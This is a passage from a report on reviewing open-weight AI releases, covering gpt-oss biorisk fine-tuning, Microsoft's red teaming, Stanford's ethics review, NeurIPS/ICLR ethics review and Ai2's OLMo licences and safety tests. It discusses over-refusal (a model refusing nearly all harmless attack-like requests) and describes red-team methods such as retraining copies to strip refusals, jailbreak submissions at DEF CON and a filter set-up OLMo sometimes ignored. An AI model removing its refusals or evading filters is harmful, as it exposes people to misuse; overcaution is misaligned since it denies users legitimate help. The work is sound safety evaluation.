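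The comparison with existing open models was less clear. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest of them in biology. In SecureBio's tests, with browsing, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. But on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as it was before retraining. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add slightly to biological risk but would not substantially advance what was possible.

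The study may have overestimated the added risk, because OpenAI retrained its own model but not its competitors'. But it may have underestimated what a determined misuser could do, because OpenAI's specialised training data was limited, its tools were fairly simple, and it did not put back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data. The results are from August 2025, and a developer making the same comparison now would be comparing its model with much stronger open models.

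A small institute cannot spend a million dollars attacking its own model, but it can run a cheaper version of the attack. The literature model's testers train a copy of it to stop refusing requests and do the same to a copy of the base model, which anyone can already download. They give both copies the same 400 expert questions about hazardous biology. The difference in scores is an estimate of what the institute's own work adds. The testers keep the copies on a secure machine and delete them after the review.

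### Mitigations

A failed test usually leads to changes and another test. The team behind Phi, Microsoft's family of small open models, calls this cycle "break-fix". The team prepares safety data, trains the model on it, measures the results and has the red team attack the most promising versions. It then bases the next round of safety data on the weaknesses the red team found. Microsoft reports that several rounds reduced the Phi 3 models' harmful output by an average of 75%.

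For an open model, reviewers also have to check whether a fix will still work after the download. Testers found that Phi-4-multimodal, which accepts speech, inferred sensitive attributes such as a speaker's personality or country of origin in 27% of test prompts. When they added an instruction telling the model not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%. The instruction is not part of the weights, so a developer who downloads the model and leaves it out may see a rate close to 27%.

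Many of the safeguards Microsoft describes for hosted products have the same weakness. Smart Impression, which drafts summaries for radiologists, is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft before it enters a patient's record. Those requirements are sensible for a medical product, but a hospital could use the literature model's weights without software that enforces them.

Fixes can also make a model less useful. Before launching its image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft changed the sensitivity of a filter to reduce the chance of generating images of children in worrying situations. The filter also blocked some harmless images, which Microsoft accepted because the risk was serious. Reviewers should ask how often both harmful and harmless requests are refused, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test that used only harmful requests.

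The literature model fails its first round of tests. The team removes the case reports and trains again from the base model. It also adds examples in which the model admits that it has found no suitable article, presents conflicting trials together, and refers questions about personal doses to a pharmacist. These are the invented results:

| Measure | Limit | First test | After the changes | Changed model, retrained not to refuse |
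|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to articles that do not exist | 1% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Summaries that omit contrary trials | 10% | 17% | 9% | 9% |
| Case-report passages repeated, in 2,000 attempts | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients' questions answered with a dose | 5% | 22% | 4% | 23% |
| Hazardous-biology score, compared with the retrained base model | +2 points | not tested | not tested | +0.8 points |

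Removing the case reports from the training data works in both versions because the model never saw them. The model repeated none of them in 2,000 attempts, which does not prove that it never will, but the true rate is probably below 0.15%. Further training can remove the model's refusal to recommend doses.

Whether that should stop the release depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, the retrained version matters most, because people who want to misuse the model will choose it. For accidents, the released version usually matters more, because a patient looking for a dose is unlikely to retrain a model first. But she may use an app whose developer unknowingly weakened the refusals while fine-tuning the model for another purpose. The reviewers therefore require the team to publish its dosing test, so that developers can run it on their own versions.

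### Documentation

The team now prepares a public model card and an internal record. The internal record can include details that aren't on the card, such as attacks that would help someone misuse the model and disagreements among the reviewers. The main job in a release review is to compare each statement on the card with the evidence.

The card may also have to say who is responsible for safeguards outside the model. Microsoft's *Fara1.5 27B*, the card for a larger successor to Fara-7B, says that developers who integrate the model directly are responsible for its safety controls and should not give it unrestricted browser access on a machine that holds anything sensitive. This advice is clear and practical, but it only helps people who read the card.

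The reviewers return the literature team's draft card twice. The first draft says the model is "suitable for clinical use", although nobody has tested it in a clinic. The reviewers replace this with a narrower claim about finding and summarising articles for trained readers. The second draft gives the 4% figure for dosing questions but not the 23% it rose to after retraining, so the team adds the higher figure.

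### Decision and written reason

The reviewers make a recommendation, and someone outside the project then decides and signs a short written explanation. The explanation should identify the model version, the tests that mattered most, the comparison behind any claim about marginal risk, the remaining risks and any conditions. It should also include any reviewer's objections. An explanation such as "the benefits outweigh the risks" is too vague, because nobody could later check whether it was right.

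Wallace and colleagues say their tests of gpt-oss contributed to OpenAI's decision but did not settle it. The results went to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who assess the evidence on dangerous capabilities and advise senior management. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the group concluded that even after the worst-case training, the larger model did not reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

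OpenAI also postponed the release twice. In June 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the model would arrive later in the summer than planned because of an unexpected research result. In July he delayed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The second delay is a rare public example of a developer delaying an open release to allow more time for review.

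The institute's research director, who has no part in the project, decides whether to release the literature model. She approves the changed version on condition that the team publishes the dosing test and answers fault reports for at least two years. She writes that the model met every limit in the form the institute will publish, that it adds less than one point to the base model's score in hazardous biology, and that retraining restores a dosing problem the base model already has. The retrained base model answered 25% of the same questions with a dose. The second round of training took longer than planned, so the weights come out a week after the conference.

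### What Microsoft's figures leave out

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features and carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews. Over 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for individual customers. In 2024, experts received more than 1,300 generative AI cases.

These figures show that review is a routine part of Microsoft's work, but not how thorough it is. At 2,500 a year, or about ten every working day, most reviews must be fairly light. That is reasonable if the sorting works, because many probably concern small changes to existing products. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Even if each covered a different release, 100 operations would reach only about 4% of 2,500 cases, although product teams and other central staff also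 do their own testing.

It is also unclear what the figure of nearly 2,500 counts. Different parts of the same report use it for cases that teams submitted for guidance, features or products that Microsoft reviewed, and releases that it assessed. One product might produce several cases, and a team might submit a case and never release anything.

Most importantly, Microsoft doesn't say alongside these figures how many releases its reviewers changed, delayed or refused. It also doesn't say how many of the cases involved open weights or how many releases it later withdrew. It had earlier withdrawn two open models, WizardLM-2 and VibeVoice. The case studies describe many changes, including those to MAI-Image-1 and Smart Impression, so the reviews clearly have some effect. But Microsoft chose which cases to publish, and all of these products reached users.

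A count of refusals would be hard to interpret on its own. Reviewers might refuse few requests because they approve everything, or because teams fix problems early and drop their worst ideas before the final decision. It would be more useful to know how many releases changed between request and decision, what changed, and how many teams abandoned their requests. An institute with 40 releases a year could publish all of this on one page.

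### Follow-up after release

Microsoft often releases hosted products in stages. Copilot Cowork, an agent that handles email and calendars, entered an early-access programme in March 2026 and became generally available in June. Between those releases, the team collected feedback and checked that the agent's safeguards worked in real use. A developer of open weights has to do this before uploading them, by giving a few trusted testers access to the model on the developer's own servers.

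Investigation is also harder with an open model. Outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without the usual audit log recording it. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in another set of security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The developer of an open model has no such records, so it has to rely on user reports, published research and its own searches for modified versions on hosting sites.

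The institute should set dates for reviewing the evidence behind its decision and list events that would prompt an earlier review. A much better method of retraining would be one such event, since the worst-case test was only as good as the methods available at the time. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it also checks other services that use similar models. A developer of open weights can do the same with its other releases.

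Five weeks after the literature model's release, a hospital librarian writes to the address on the model card to report that the model recommended an article its journal had retracted two years earlier. The contact asks which version she is using, and the team reproduces the fault. The list of harms had not included retractions. In a new test, 6% of the summaries rely on at least one retracted article.

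The team updates its search software to check papers against a public list of retractions and trains the model to mention retractions in its summaries. The new version's data and abilities have barely changed, so the reviewers give it a short review and repeat the tests from the first release to make sure nothing has become worse. The contact corrects the card, writes to the 60 users who left an address and asks the developers of two modified versions to update them. One agrees and the other does not reply.

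## Can review begin before there is a model to release?

The literature-search team had to train its model twice, partly because nobody outside the project had looked at the data before the first run. If a reviewer had seen the file list before that run, the team could have removed the 12,000 case reports in an afternoon and might have kept its conference date. An early-stage review is a check of a project while the team can still easily change its aims, data or design.

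A review of only a two-page proposal would probably not have caught the problem with retracted articles, which the pharmacist and the librarian missed even with a nearly finished model to discuss.

### The trade-off between early and late review

Weidinger and colleagues connect this problem to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, but by then it is hard to change. They recommend testing a model at several points in its development. Tests during training can shape the model more than tests just before launch, but only if researchers already know which early measurements indicate later harm.

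A project gets harder to change at each stage. While it is a proposal, the team can switch to a different dataset by editing a paragraph. After the team has collected the data, switching means throwing away work, and after training it also means paying for the computing again. Once a partner has announced a launch date, a change could also hurt people's reputations.

Early reviewers also make mistakes. They may demand protection against a harm that the finished model is too weak to cause, discourage a project whose benefits nobody can demonstrate yet, or approve a plan that the team later changes. Early approval should therefore allow a team to start work but not to publish the result.

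### What reviewers ask at the start

Six questions cover most of what an early reviewer needs to know. The answers below are what the literature team might have written.

| Question | Possible answer | What reviewers could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the project for? | Helping doctors find and summarise articles | Ask for a clinical test if the team wants to claim clinical use |
| Where does the data come from? | Medical journals, including case reports | Have the case reports removed before training |
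| Whom could it affect? | Doctors, their patients, people described in articles | Bring in a pharmacist while the team is still choosing training examples |
| How might people misuse it? | To get doses without a doctor, or to study pathogens | Plan any filtering of the training data and the comparison with the base model |
| In what form will the team release it? | Weights that anyone can download | Ask whether a hosted demo would serve the purpose |
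| Which result would bring it back? | A hazardous-biology score above an agreed limit | Write down the limit and who will report it |

A team that is unsure which form of release to choose should plan for the narrower one. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a developer can later disclose what it has withheld.

The last question partly makes up for what reviewers cannot foresee. A project should come back for review if a test result warrants it, or if the team adds a new source of data, moves to a much more capable base model or decides to publish weights instead of a demo. The team will notice these changes without having to judge how risky they are.

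Simply putting the questions on a form may achieve little. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a UK research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Most applicants listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

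### Human-subjects review covers something else

Universities already review some research before it starts. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on human subjects before researchers collect any data. The system grew out of abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and is meant to protect participants.

Institutional review boards do not protect society at large. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) quotes the federal instruction that boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a team builds a tool to diagnose cancer, the board will ask whether the patients consented and how the team stores their records, but not whether insurers could use the tool to refuse claims. If a project uses only public text and has no participants, many boards will decline to review it.

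In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Stanford bioethicist David Magnus describes a project to develop wearable robots. The researchers had carefully considered every risk to the volunteers in their laboratory, but not the privacy problems that might arise once people wore the devices in daily life. A project like this needs both kinds of review, since passing one is little evidence that it would pass the other.

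### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to address harms that IRBs leave out. It is the best-documented trial of early-stage review in AI. Researchers who won a grant from Stanford HAI had to complete the review before receiving the money.

Applicants submitted a statement of at least a page with their proposal. In the first part, they described the risks to the society they were studying, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they gave a general principle for reducing each risk and the design decision that would apply it. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

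Stanford HAI judged scientific merit first and sent the ESR only the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from another. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments, and the whole panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel then recommended funding or asked the researchers to reply, which could lead to further rounds or a meeting. It could also recommend against funding, but Stanford HAI made the final decision.

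In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals: 6 for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a reply from all 6 large projects and 10 of the seed projects (39% of the total), and it eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. The panel passed 18 of those 26 without asking for a reply, so even a light review often identified new risks.

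Researchers' commitments varied in strength. One team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students learning over the long term. The panel pointed out that such a system might learn to concentrate on the students most likely to stay and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The panel also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team committed to designing for classrooms with a teacher present, testing with diverse groups of students and consulting experts in educational equity.

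Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The team's final commitment was to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. A company that copied the sensor could ignore these explanations, much as someone who downloads a model can ignore its model card.

### What the researchers said had changed

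Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those the panel had not asked to reply would do so only if they had to. Overall, 58% felt that the ESR had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study published in PNAS, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. If the review had influenced none of the projects that did not answer, the figure for all 35 would be about 38%.

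The effect looks more modest in the interviews. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, from 15 projects, 4 could name a concrete change they had made. One had reorganised a study of well-being in buildings around how to protect privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to point to changes but expected the review to affect their work. Even a review at the funding stage can come too late for some decisions. One researcher said the panel's comments might have changed the project if they had come sooner, but they concerned data that the team had already collected.

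Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They did not measure the researchers' attitudes before the review, so some of the apparent influence may reflect habits the researchers already had. A few participants had applied to the programme because of the review, which probably made the group more favourable to it than other researchers would be. The study had no comparison group, and nobody checked the researchers' accounts against finished projects.

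In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024. The proposals came from over 250 researchers and were worth more than $67 million in total. The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening existing inequalities (60%). The submission does not report how many projects changed or whether researchers kept their commitments, so the first-year study is still the main evidence of an effect.

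It does describe one case that resembles a decision about open weights. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and while writing their statement they saw that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor its use. The panel encouraged them to do more, because the tool would attract malicious users. The team consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and went back to the ESR, which began to develop a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The team still had time to take these steps because the concern came up before there was a tool to release.

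### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has tried to influence research at a later stage, when authors submit finished papers. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words and devoted more words to benefits than to harms. About 10% of all papers, and 25% of theory papers, effectively opted out, often by writing that the requirement was not applicable.

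Authors had little reason to put effort into their statements, because the conference had told them it would not reject a paper solely for its statement. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) reports that more than three-quarters of the surveyed researchers who had submitted papers thought nobody took the statements into account. Some authors still took them seriously. The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that included whether authors had discussed possible harms.

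### Ethics review at NeurIPS

The conference also introduced ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers could flag a paper, and if it was otherwise strong, it went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. They examined 13 papers, of which the conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions such as a clearer account of the risks or the removal of a problematic dataset. In *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, a theoretical computer scientist objected that outsiders could not tell which criteria had led to the rejections.

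The NeurIPS 2021 ethics review covered flagged papers of any quality. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. That paper might have been accepted if the review had started earlier.

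Whether a paper received an ethics review depended heavily on who read it. As part of a wider experiment, the organisers sent 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only 3. When two ethics specialists reviewed the same paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it raised an ethical issue.

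Technical reviewers also missed papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The organisers found these papers late in the review process by searching for the datasets' names. An in-house team can run the same search on a project plan in a few minutes, without relying on a reviewer's judgement.

Data caused more problems than anything else. In 2023, NeurIPS flagged 11% of submissions to its datasets and benchmarks track, compared with 3% in the main track. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) confirmed problems in 31 flagged dataset papers and judged 29 of them serious or severe. The problems included consent, privacy and material copied from websites. Researchers settle most of these matters before training, so an early-stage review with little time should focus on the data.

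*NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026) shows that NeurIPS still runs its ethics review. NeurIPS doesn't publish which submissions reviewers have flagged, and authors whose papers are accepted can choose whether to make their ethics reviews public.

### Does late criticism change the research?

ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews even when it rejects a paper, so outsiders can follow what authors do next. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that appeared elsewhere after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them.

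| What changed in relation to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In a closer reading of 25 review histories, the researchers found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. They recommend that conferences review a project's ethics before its authors can submit a full paper.

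Not all of the 83% who left their methods alone were ignoring a valid concern. The NeurIPS 2022 organisers found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers, and there is no reason to think ICLR's reviewers were more accurate. The study also leaves out projects abandoned after a flag. But some of the 76 teams that changed their methods may have done so for unrelated reasons.

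The findings suggest that the power to withhold publication or funding matters as well as timing. The eight conditionally accepted papers at NeurIPS were reviewed just as late as the ICLR papers, but their authors had to satisfy the organisers before they could publish. Stanford's review came early and also controlled the money, so the first-year study cannot separate the effect of timing from that of the funding condition.

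### What carries over to a company or institute

Some organisations already involve ethics reviewers in research. Microsoft Research set up a review programme in 2013, which influenced Stanford's design, and Ai2 had an ethics review committee for its OLMo language models. An organisation that wants to copy the ESR needs something it can withhold until review is complete, as the ESR does with grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest staff positions, including internships. Computing time may work better for a project that trains a model, because the team has to request it before training, the most expensive step. The condition would also be harder to avoid, because a Stanford researcher could take a rejected idea to another funder, but an employee usually has nowhere else to train a large model.

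Other features of the ESR are harder to reproduce. If the panel had serious doubts about a proposal, Stanford HAI could fund a different one. A company that has promised a product to its customers may have no alternative, and its reviewers will know that. Stanford also kept the first round of comments anonymous so that professors could criticise their colleagues' work. At an institute with three reviewers, colleagues would guess who wrote what, but the single point of contact can at least send the comments in the whole team's name.

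The workload seems manageable, judging by another set of invented figures for the same institute. Suppose its researchers start 60 projects a year, 40 of which lead to a release, and a reviewer needs one day to read and comment on each project's short statement. If 40% of projects need further discussion, about the same share as at Stanford, and each discussion takes two reviewer-days, the total is 60 + 48 = 108 reviewer-days. The three reviewers have roughly 360 days a year outside release reviews, though they also need that time for user reports and guidelines. They could save some time by having trained researchers in the project groups clear the simplest statements.

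IRBs require researchers to submit an amendment when they change an approved design, while the ESR planned to check projects only through their annual grant reports. A team could train and publish a model between two reports. An institute should therefore adopt the IRB rule and require a short amendment whenever one of the agreed events occurs. It should not let the team upload weights under an approval that covered only a demo.

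An institute can also collect better evidence than Stanford did. It could pilot early-stage review before making it permanent. Half of its research groups, chosen at random, would start in January and the other half a year later. Every team would file its plan at the start, and someone outside the project would compare that plan with what the team released. The institute would count changes to data and design, problems that reviewers found only at the release stage, and days lost to retraining. With 40 releases a year, the pilot could detect only large effects, but it would have a comparison group and would not depend on researchers' accounts of whether the review had influenced them.

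## How did Ai2 organise review of its fully open models?

Ai2, a non-profit in Seattle, makes its language models fully open, so its reviewers have more to check than those at a developer that releases only weights. When Ai2 announced its OLMo language model in May 2023, months before the model was due, it had already set up an ethics review committee of internal and external advisers to give feedback throughout the project, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The OLMo team was also working with Ai2's lawyers and outside legal experts on intellectual property.

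A committee that starts this early can influence the choice of data as well as the final release. But Ai2 does not seem to have named the advisers, said whether the team had to follow their advice, or given an example of advice that changed the project. Ai2's early licences give a better idea of how it assessed risk.

### The ImpACT licences

Later in 2023 Ai2 introduced a family of licences called ImpACT, named after its values of impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. These behavioural-use licences let people use and modify a work but forbid listed uses. A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rated each model or dataset as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determined what users could do with it. Dumas, Nam and colleagues explain in *The AI2 ImpACT License Project* that a dataset of public information and a dataset of health records would ordinarily carry the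 same licence, although their potential for harm is very different.

The raters considered how likely an artifact was to cause six kinds of harm, and how serious each would be:

- discrimination and toxic language;
- exposure of private or dangerous information;
- false or misleading information;
- deliberate misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks;
- harm to people who trust a conversational system too much;
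- greater inequality, if widely used applications benefit some groups more than others.

They also considered how unusual and new the artifact was. This resembles assessing marginal risk, because an artifact with no close substitute adds more to what people can already do. Dumas and colleagues do not explain how much weight this factor carried.

Ai2's plain-language summary of the licences sets out the three tiers:

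| What the licence allowed or required | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the artifact and build on it internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pass on the original artifact | Yes | No | No |
| Publish a derivative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complete an impact report before publishing a derivative | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Avoid the prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The licences defined derivatives broadly, to include fine-tuned Ai2 models, new models trained on an Ai2 dataset, and applications built around an Ai2 model or dataset. The definition also covered any new dataset that contained an entire Ai2 dataset. This left a gap in the medium tier, where users could not pass on the original dataset but apparently could publish an expanded version under the same use restrictions.

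A Derivative Impact Report was a public form, meant to take a few minutes, on what the derivative was for and how its developer had made it. Dumas and colleagues list its topics as intended uses, energy use, data sources and funding. Ai2 relied on developers to answer honestly and protected them from liability for what they disclosed in good faith. It also reserved the right to publicly name anyone who broke the use restrictions and did not correct the violation within 30 days. Ai2 planned to display the reports on its website, but there seems to be no public count of how many it received.

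Ai2's three risk ratings set the terms on which it released an artifact. None of them meant withholding it, and even the high-risk licence let outsiders use the artifact internally. Jennifer Dumas, Ai2's general counsel and the leader of the licence project, spoke of "decision points" throughout development in GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*, but Ai2 has given few details of what happened at them.

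### Dolma as a medium-risk dataset

The first artifact of the OLMo project was Dolma, a dataset of three trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Ai2 released it in August 2023 with a medium-risk rating. According to *Ai2 Dolma* (Soldaini, 2023), researchers had to give their contact details and intended use, disclose any derivative, pass on the same restrictions, and agree not to use Dolma for purposes such as military surveillance or disinformation.

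Soldaini also gives the clearest account of early-stage review at Ai2. The team consulted legal and ethics experts early and used their feedback to assess decisions about the data case by case. It masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and removed text that an automatic classifier judged more than 60% likely to be harmful or obscene. People could ask Ai2 to remove their personal data. Soldaini does not identify which measures came from the experts. Nor does it explain why Dolma was rated medium rather than high risk, so another institute could copy the safeguards but not the reasoning behind the rating.

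### The move to permissive licences

Ai2 had carried out an internal risk analysis of the planned OLMo releases and expected to use the ImpACT licences for them. But in February 2024 it released the weights of the first OLMo models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use. For about two months, an outside group that published a model trained on Dolma had to pass on Ai2's restrictions, even though Ai2's own model trained on Dolma carried none.

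Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) defend the model's open release in the ethics statement of *OLMo*. They argue that openness is essential for understanding what language models can do, and that it saves others the cost and environmental impact of training the same model again. They accept that people might use OLMo harmfully but expect openness to speed up research on preventing such harm. They add that other developers had released comparable models under very permissive licences in the previous year, so a stricter licence for OLMo "would not remove the overall risk in the field".

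Ai2 then moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a data licence that allows any use with attribution, on 15 April 2024. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) attributes the change to user feedback. Researchers had used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not expected, such as working out what data closed models might have been trained on, training multilingual models and testing cheaper training methods. Ai2 concluded that this work needed a more flexible licence. People who had already downloaded Dolma could use their copies under the new terms.

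Dolma's new licence had another advantage, which Ai2 did not mention. A participant in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* thought that, with this licence, OLMo probably met the Open Source Initiative's proposed definition of open-source AI.

Ai2 did not report a new risk rating for Dolma or any advice from its ethics committee on the change. It acknowledged that its tools for removing personal information and hateful content were imperfect, as they had been when it rated the dataset medium risk. The reviewers may have reviewed the dataset again and agreed to the change, but there is no public record of this.

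### Would a stricter licence have reduced the risk?

The argument about comparable models is fairly strong for the first OLMo weights, because someone who wanted a model like OLMo for a harmful purpose already had several to choose from. On eight tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo averaged 69.3%. Among other open-weight models of that size, Llama 2 averaged 70.5%, Falcon 70.3% and MPT 69.8%.

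OLMo also gave a user who wanted toxic text little that was new. An early OLMo model card on Hugging Face carried a warning that the model had no specific safety filter or safety training data. In a test that encourages models to write toxic sentences about groups of people, the base version of OLMo did so 81.4% of the time. Further training as a chat assistant reduced this to 1.7%. But Falcon's published chat version, at 70.7%, was not much better than OLMo's base model. These comparisons cover only general ability and one kind of harmful output. The team did not test how useful each model would be for other harms, such as fraud.

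The argument is weaker for Dolma. Soldaini described it as the largest open dataset at the time of its release, so Ai2 had no equivalent to point to, and under Ai2's criteria Dolma's uniqueness counted towards its rating. Comparable datasets may have appeared by April 2024, but Ai2 did not argue this. However, about 82% of the tokens in the version that Groeneveld and colleagues describe came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of the text was therefore already available to anyone who could process it, although Ai2 had done the processing for them.

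A restrictive licence can also help a publisher warn users about problems found later, a benefit the argument does not account for. Under the ImpACT terms, Ai2 collected the contact details and plans of people who downloaded Dolma, so it could have written to them if it had later found medical records in the data. ODC-BY does not require users to identify themselves to Ai2, so when Ai2 changed the licence, it gave up a way to warn them as well as a set of restrictions.

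The "would not remove the overall risk" test is also very easy to pass, because no single developer's licence could remove that risk. If every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, which is the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues describe. Ai2's comparison was reasonable for a model slightly weaker than its rivals. A developer should repeat the comparison for each release, especially when its new model is stronger than the alternatives.

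### The Safety Committee and the Safety Review Board

On 8 August 2024 Ai2 announced that it had established two review bodies, a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) describes them in a few lines. They review research at Ai2 to make sure it meets "the highest bar" for ethical, human-centred work. Ai2 says this is closely aligned with its part in NAIRR, a US programme that gives researchers access to computing and other AI resources, and with its other partnerships.

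Ai2 does not seem to have published anything else about how the two bodies work. The missing information includes

- who their members are, and whether any come from outside Ai2;
- how the two bodies divide the work;
- which projects they must review, and at what stage;
- whether they can delay or stop a release;
- whether they replaced the ethics review committee of 2023;
- whether Ai2 piloted the process before making it permanent;
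- what they have decided.

The names suggest that the committee might set policy while the board reviews projects, but that is a guess. The announcement is good evidence that Ai2 intended to review its research, but not that either body has changed a project.

### A public test of OLMo's safety programme

Another group, a panel from OLMo's safety programme, is much better documented. The day after the announcement, it began judging reports of faults in the model at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, which Ai2 ran with the UL Research Institutes, a safety science organisation, and others. The panel's members worked in language-model research, AI safety, computer security and law. It isn't clear whether any of them also sat on the Safety Committee or the Safety Review Board.

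Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports. To win a reward, a participant had to show, with enough evidence, that OLMo's behaviour contradicted its model card in a way that mattered. The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available and could also change the model card.

Each report needed something like a small peer review, so the panel checked the simplest criteria first and returned most submissions at that stage. Many participants had sent a single prompt that made the model misbehave, but the panel wanted evidence of a pattern and paid $500 for it. It also introduced a $50 reward for interesting single examples, but after the first day it stopped paying this for jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past safeguards) because so many participants sent them.

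One participant noticed that the card could be read as supporting every common use of a language model, including legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up. After reviewing this evidence, Ai2 staff on the panel changed the card to rule out legal advice. The correction may be less impressive than it looks, because the organisers had deliberately overstated the card's claims to give participants something to disprove, and another Ai2 document already ruled out legal advice.

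The panel also found a mistake in its own set-up. At the event, OLMo ran with WildGuard, a separate Ai2 model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content. The system was supposed to refuse when WildGuard detected a problem. Instead, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. People who download the models could make the same mistake as the developer's own collaborators, so a review of an open model that depends on a separate filter should include the instructions for connecting the two.

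The process also had smaller faults. In June 2024, Mihaiii reported in *The link to the AI2 responsible user guidelines is broken* that people had to accept Ai2's guidelines before downloading WildGuard, but the link to them did not work. Ai2 fixed the link. A reviewer could have found the problem in a minute by following the steps a new user would take.

People had been downloading OLMo since February, so the DEF CON exercise could improve only the documentation and later versions. McGregor and colleagues, who include Ai2 staff, call the exercise a trial and recommend that other developers set up similar programmes.

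### Olmo 3's safety tests

Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 and an improved version, Olmo 3.1, on 12 December, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ten safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. The team used six during development, mainly to measure whether the models refused harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. It kept the other four until later so that it could not adjust the training to suit them. Those four cover toxic language, resistance to jailbreaks, social stereotypes and knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks.

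The table compares the largest Olmo reasoning models, which reason step by step before answering, with Qwen 3 and K2-V2. Qwen 3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and K2-V2 is a fully open model from the LLM360 project.

| Test | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | K2-V2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks refused | 20.2% | 54.7% | 59.0% | 100% |
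| Other disguised harmful requests refused (WildJailbreak) | 25.6% | 71.7% | 12.6% | 99.6% |
| Harmless requests written to look like attacks, answered | 99.7% | 92.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| Hazardous-knowledge questions answered correctly | 65.2% | 67.3% | 76.0% | 64.4% |

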